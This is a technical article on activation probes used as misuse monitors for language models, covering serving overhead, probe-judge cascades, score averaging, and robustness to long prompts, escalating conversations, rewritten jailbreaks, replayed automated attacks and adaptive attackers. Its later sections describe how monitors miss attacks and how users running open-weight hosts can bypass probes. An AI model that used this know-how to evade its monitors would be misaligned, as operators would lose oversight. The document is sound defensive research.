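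Khatri measured the overhead only with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the host's own time. On a graphics card, the host would take much less time per token, so the same delay would be a larger share. Quantization would also increase the share, since it speeds up the host's text generation but not the probes.

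Alfano and colleagues provide a more realistic measurement. They built the Iris Cyber Probe into vLLM and SGLang and tested the SGLang version with Beam on four Nvidia B300 graphics cards serving 64 simultaneous users. The system released each token only after the probe had scored it.

| Setup | Loss of total throughput | Loss of throughput per card |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe shares one of the four cards | 4.8% | 4.8% |
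| Probe has a fifth card | 0.6% | About 20% |

The last column is the total divided by the number of cards. A fifth card gives users nearly the original speed, but sharing a card is cheaper unless other hosts can use the fifth one too. With a shared card, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which few people would notice in a chat.

Beam uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the probe adds only about 0.0015% to the operations. Most of the 4.8% loss must therefore come from moving activations, scheduling the probe and waiting for its scores. A team that wants to reduce the loss should look at the serving code before choosing a simpler probe.

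### Sending a few cases to a judge

A cascade uses a cheap classifier to screen everything and a more expensive one to check selected cases. Take a service that receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its probe sends the 5% with the highest scores to a judge, including 90% of the harmful ones. Suppose the judge flags 90% of the harmful requests it reads and 1% of the harmless ones:

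| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Requests the judge reads | 900 | 49,100 |
| Requests the judge flags | 810 | 491 |

If the judge read every request, it would catch 900 harmful ones but also flag 9,990 harmless ones. The cascade catches 90 fewer harmful requests but raises about a twentieth as many false alarms, so 62% of its alarms are correct instead of 8%. It also needs a twentieth of the judge's computation. The example assumes that the probe and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If the judge is more likely to flag a harmless request that the probe has also wrongly flagged, the cascade will raise more false alarms.

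The cascade misses 190 harmful requests. The judge wrongly clears 90 of them, which a better judge might catch. The probe never sends it the other 100, so even a perfect judge could catch no more than 900. Catching more requires a better probe or a lower probe threshold, and lowering the threshold sends more traffic to the judge.

These 100 misses are also hard to find because they are scattered among 950,000 unreviewed requests, about one in every 9,500. To find 20 of them by random sampling, the judge would have to process about 190,000 extra requests, nearly four times its normal load. Regularly sending known violations through the system is a way to estimate the probe's recall with less computation, provided they resemble the real ones.

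The operator can monitor, without labels, the share of traffic that the probe escalates to the judge. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and this share is 5%. If an update to the host model raises every score by half a standard deviation, the share grows to about 13%, and the judge may not be able to keep up. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the share drops to 1.6%. The judge then costs less to run, but for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, the share of violations that reach it falls from 75% to 57%. Quantization alone is unlikely to cause a shift this large, but fine-tuning can.

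Because the probe does most of the screening, the service can use a better judge. A 70-billion-parameter judge that reads 5% of the traffic needs less than half the computation of an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads all of it. The larger judge can also reason about the written policy before answering, since this delays only the requests it reads. Most of those delayed requests are harmless, though.

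### Letting the probe decide clear cases

In the example, the judge reviews every alarm. Other cascades also let the probe flag the clearest violations by itself. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For a probe score $s$,

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{the judge's verdict} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

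A cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and the judge decides the rest, can make fewer mistakes than the judge alone if the probe is more accurate on the clear cases. Suppose 90% of requests are clear, and on these the probe is wrong 0.5% of the time and the judge 1%. On the remaining 10%, the probe is wrong 15% of the time and the judge 8%. The overall error rate is then 1.95% for the probe alone, 1.7% for the judge alone and 1.25% for the cascade.

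Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern for requests that could help with cyberattacks. A cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. Sending still more requests to Flash made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive judge, gave a worse trade-off at every cost level.

The evidence for the lower error is weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers used test results to choose the best point on the curve. The size of the saving is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every request cost the same, these shares would reduce the cost by a factor of about 12 or 33, although the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. Even a 12-fold reduction would be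 a large saving with little or no loss of accuracy.

McKenzie and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a judge, defining uncertain cases as those with probe scores close to the median. They averaged the probe's and judge's scores for those cases. With a fine-tuned Llama-8B as the judge, the cascade sent only 40% of the conversations to the judge and matched the performance of running it on all of them. With the strongest judge, a prompted Llama-70B, the cascade came close to the judge's accuracy but didn't exceed it.

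Their rule of sending the judge the conversations closest to the median score would fail in most live services. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the median request is harmless, and a judge that reads the 5% closest to it would see almost none of the violations, which have the highest scores. A live service should instead send the judge the requests that score closest to the probe's decision threshold.

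### Combining the scores

When the judge also produces a score, the cascade can combine it with the probe's score instead of discarding the latter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the strongest results for this design. In its experiment on weapons of mass destruction, the linear probe described earlier screened every exchange. If the probe's score passed a threshold, a small classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored the exchange, and the system averaged the two raw scores. This let through fewer attacks than running the small classifier on every exchange, and used about 100 times less computation.

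Averaging helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. This removes 25% of the variance at a correlation of 0.5, but only 5% at 0.9. The Anthropic team found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so adding the probe improved the small classifier more than adding a second text classifier did, even though the probe added almost no compute. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a weaker language model together could outperform either one.

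The production system follows the same plan but gives the probe's raw score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. If the probe outputs 2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. The table compares the production system with three earlier designs. An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request it answers.

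| System | Computation | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first stage of a cascade has to use very little compute because it reads every exchange. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which read about 10% of exchanges. If running the second classifier on all traffic counts as 1, the first stage used about 0.33 and the second about 0.10, so the first accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removed nearly all of that stage's compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which reduced the total from about 0.43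 to 0.055, consistent with the reported eightfold saving.

A share of 5.5% means a saving of about 18 times compared with running the second classifier on everything. The saving in the experiment was 100 times, so it depends heavily on the traffic and the threshold. The team also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. In a cascade, the main effect of these false flags is a second check.

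## How do probes hold up on unfamiliar inputs and under attack?

A probe can do well on held-out test data and still fail in deployment, even if the host model hasn't changed, because users send inputs unlike any its developers collected. A prompt may run to a million tokens, or a conversation may turn harmful only after several innocent exchanges. Some users will also try to get past the probe.

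### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyber misuse on 3,175 examples, nearly all short prompts. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, built by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. Three other test sets contained conversations that escalate over several turns, short attacks combined with publicly known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. The researchers chose the probes' thresholds on short validation prompts and did not change them for these tests.

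The third column gives the percentage of harmless long prompts that each detector flagged. The other columns give the percentage of attacks that each detector missed.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Harmless long prompts flagged | Escalating conversations | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
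| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention within windows, then the maximum | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |
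| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |

The ordinary attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It missed the long attacks because the harmful request got too little weight among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. It flagged no harmless long prompts here, although Kramár and colleagues describe false alarms as this design's weakness on long inputs. The highest-moving-average probe caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of a small set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

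Computing attention within short windows largely solved the problem with long inputs, without any long training examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Some judges also do poorly on long inputs; Flash Lite, for example, missed more than half of the long attacks.

A single summary figure can hide a probe's failure on long attacks. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of them, but its weighted error was only 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the windowed probe. The researchers used this weighted error to compare detectors.

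Alfano and colleagues studied long synthetic conversations that grew naturally, turn by turn. The Iris Cyber Probe and the judges all became worse at locating harmful chunks as the preceding text got longer, but the probe outperformed the judges at every length. Only 29 conversations ran past 128,000 tokens, and later chunks may differ in content, so length may not be the cause.

The harmless coding sessions described earlier are up to 1.02 million tokens long, but the researchers cut training conversations off at about 221,000. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged about a third as many of the harmless sessions as fixed-query attention did. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, it also flagged fewer than either fixed-query attention or the small network without memory.

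### Escalating conversations, disguises and varied training data

The windowed design helped much less on the other test sets. It missed 26% of escalating conversations, compared with 36% for the ordinary attention probe, and 42% of rewritten attacks, almost the same as the ordinary probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of each. On known jailbreaks, however, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

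Reducing false alarms also hurts detection of unfamiliar attacks the most. Kramár and colleagues selected probes and thresholds again, giving missed attacks a fifth of their original weight. The windowed probe's false alarm rate on ordinary short requests fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate rose from 9% to 17% on short attacks and from 42% to 70% on rewritten attacks.

The paper concludes that broad robustness requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Its evidence for the value of varied data is thin, because it separately tests the effect of adding only one kind of data, long prompts. The training set had only 41 escalating conversations, and the paper doesn't compare probes trained with and without them.

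Alfano and colleagues tested the effect of varied training data more directly. They trained one probe only on synthetic conversations from their own automated attacks, and another on a mixture that also included conversations from deployment and data vendors. Each training set had a little over 300,000 labelled chunks. The scores below are chunk-level AUROCs, restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10% and rescaled as before.

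| Training data | New synthetic conversations | Deployment and vendor conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

More varied training data raised the probe's score by 0.138 on the unfamiliar sources and lowered it by 0.007 on the familiar one. Changes within the synthetic data had little effect. A probe trained on simulated tool responses scored 0.892 on conversations in which the tools really ran, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on such conversations. Training on direct requests and testing on adversarial ones lowered the score by only 0.007. A developer who had tested only these variations would have expected the probe to do far better on real traffic than it did.

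### Between safety and compliance

A bigger change is to use the probe for a different kind of judgement. Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on seven datasets of harmful content and tested it on four compliance datasets, then did the reverse. The average AUROC was close to chance in both directions, at 0.476 when tested on compliance and 0.552 when tested on harmful content.

The scores behind the first average vary widely. The safety probe scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, but 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance cases and 0.314 on its law cases. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the probe usually ranked the compliant text as worse than the violating one. This is more dangerous than a random ranking, because an operator who trusted the alarms would mostly stop acceptable texts.

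The researchers also trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on every other dataset. The following table shows the AUROCs averaged by group. The first cell is blank because the OmniCompliance group has only one dataset.

| Trained on | OmniCompliance | TRIDENT | Safety datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OmniCompliance | – | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Another TRIDENT dataset, or TRIDENT | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
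| Another safety dataset, or safety | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that probes transfer within a family of tasks and fail between families, but the grid suggests a different boundary. OmniCompliance has more in common with the safety datasets than with TRIDENT, even though the paper groups it with TRIDENT as compliance data. One plausible reason is that OmniCompliance and the safety datasets both describe bad conduct in alarming terms, while TRIDENT's two classes differ mainly in form.

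In a further test on contract clauses, a probe trained on compliance data scored 0.515 at recognising unfair terms, while one trained on safety data scored 0.688. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer to it, so a team has to test the probe on labelled texts from the new task.

### When the ranking transfers and the threshold doesn't

Probes kept nearly all of their AUROC when moved between the 20 areas of OmniCompliance, but a threshold set in one area sometimes flagged more than a quarter of the acceptable cases in another. A new topic can cause this by shifting every score in the same direction, as can an update to the host model.

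Suppose the shop's probe gives acceptable refund replies scores of −3, −2 and −1 and violating ones 1, 2 and 3, with a threshold of 0. The shop then starts selling insurance, and words about losses and rejected claims add 2.5 to every score. Acceptable replies now score −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and violating ones 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The violating replies still score higher than all the acceptable ones, but the probe now flags two of the three acceptable replies. Raising the threshold to 2.5 fixes this without changing the probe's weights.

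The Iris Cyber Probe shows the same effect in realistic data. At its 5% setting, it flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations overall, but the rate varied by source. It was 2.5% for synthetic conversations, 6.9% for those from deployment, 9.6% for those from one data vendor and 19% for those from another, the AI security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 9 points, because that set had few harmless conversations.

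However, a new threshold can't fix every drop in performance. To catch 95% of violations, Sadhu and colleagues' probes had to flag 28% of acceptable cases in the area they were trained on and an average of 35% in another area. In the worst 5% of pairs of training and test areas, they had to flag at least 77%. This measure normally uses whichever threshold reaches 95% recall on the new data, so the increase suggests that the probes rank the hardest violations less well in new areas, although the paper presents it as a threshold problem. Such a change in ranking barely affects AUROC.

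Before recalibrating, a team should check that the probe still ranks violations above acceptable texts. With twenty of each from the new source, the AUROC of a probe at chance has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to expose a useless or reversed probe. If the ranking is still good, the team can reset the threshold on acceptable texts from the new source and measure recall again, as it would after an update to the host model. Separate thresholds for each source, or for short and long sessions, can keep one group of users from receiving most of the false alarms. If the ranking is no longer good, the team has to add examples from the new source to the training data.

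Recalibration also matters when people read the scores as probabilities. Sadhu and colleagues converted their scores into probabilities, which were off by about 2 percentage points on average within an area and 16 points in other areas.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Most of the inputs so far did not come from an attacker pursuing a goal. Alfano and colleagues also tested the Iris Cyber Probe on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attempts and counted those the probe had not flagged by the end of Beam's answer.

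At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before the answer began and another 24 during the answer. The other 87 successes, 0.56% of all attempts, went unflagged. If only flags raised before the answer count, the unflagged share rises to 0.72% of all attempts.

The remaining unflagged successes were concentrated in 16 of the 88 behaviours, whereas Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 before monitoring. If Shade made a similar number of attempts on each behaviour, about 3% of its attempts on those 16 succeeded without an alarm. A persistent attacker would then need about 32 tries on average to get one unflagged success on one of them. The failed tries may also raise alarms, so a service that tracks alarms by account has a chance to step in before one works.

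Most importantly, Shade attacked Beam without the probe, so it got no feedback that could help it evade the probe. The fall from 8.27% to 0.56% measures how well the probe catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the probe might do considerably better.

Alfano and colleagues also ran their three prompted judges on the recorded attacks. They show the results only in a chart, without giving the numbers, and do not compare them with the probe's.

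### Attackers who get feedback

Kramár and colleagues told an automated attacker after each attempt whether it had passed the monitor and whether Gemini's answer was harmful. About 20% of first attempts succeeded on both counts, and 26% did after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions. Learning from failures worked no better than making the same number of fresh attempts. With a 20% chance each time, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, though the true figure is lower if some requests resist every attempt. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

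The most encouraging evidence comes from human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's combination of a linear probe and a text classifier. They looked for a single strategy that would get the protected model to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Nobody found one, and the attackers discovered serious weaknesses at a lower rate than in the earlier systems.

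That result applies to the whole system, since the attackers did not face the probe on its own. It also does not prove that no such strategy exists. The previous design, a cascade of two text classifiers, also survived its official test, but experts outside the programme later broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. In general, an adversary who knows a probe and can optimise inputs against it can defeat it.

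### When the user runs the host

All of these tests assume that whoever runs the host wants the probe to work. That may not be true with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the probe, ignore its score or alter the host, and a more accurate probe would not prevent this. Quantization makes this situation more common, because 4-bit weights let many more people run a capable model at home.

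Suppose the shop puts a small 4-bit assistant inside its phone app. A probe could stop the assistant from accidentally promising a late refund to an ordinary customer. But a customer who has modified the app could bypass the probe, so the shop still has to check every refund on its own server.

A probe can protect a service that runs an open-weight model for customers who send only text, because those customers cannot reach the activations. If the operator also publishes the probe, an attacker can study the probe and the model privately without setting off an alarm. Keeping the probe's weights secret is therefore sensible, but it is a weaker defence than it would be if the model were also secret, because anyone can examine an open-weight model.

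None of these four groups reports a robustness test on a host it describes as quantized. Sadhu and colleagues tested their two 8-bit hosts only on the kind of cases used to train the probes. Alfano and colleagues served Beam with 4-bit weights in their speed tests but don't state its precision for the attack replay. Quantization alone did little harm to Duan's probes, so the change in inputs will probably matter more than the rounding. Long sessions with a quantized attention cache are the least certain case, because they combine a difficult input with a source of error that Duan's benchmark left out.

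A team can test whether quantization hurts a probe more on unfamiliar texts by running the probe on the same familiar and unfamiliar texts with both the 16-bit and the quantized host model. If quantization lowers recall by one point on familiar texts and by ten on unfamiliar ones such as long sessions, the ordinary post-quantization test, which uses only familiar texts, would miss most of the loss.
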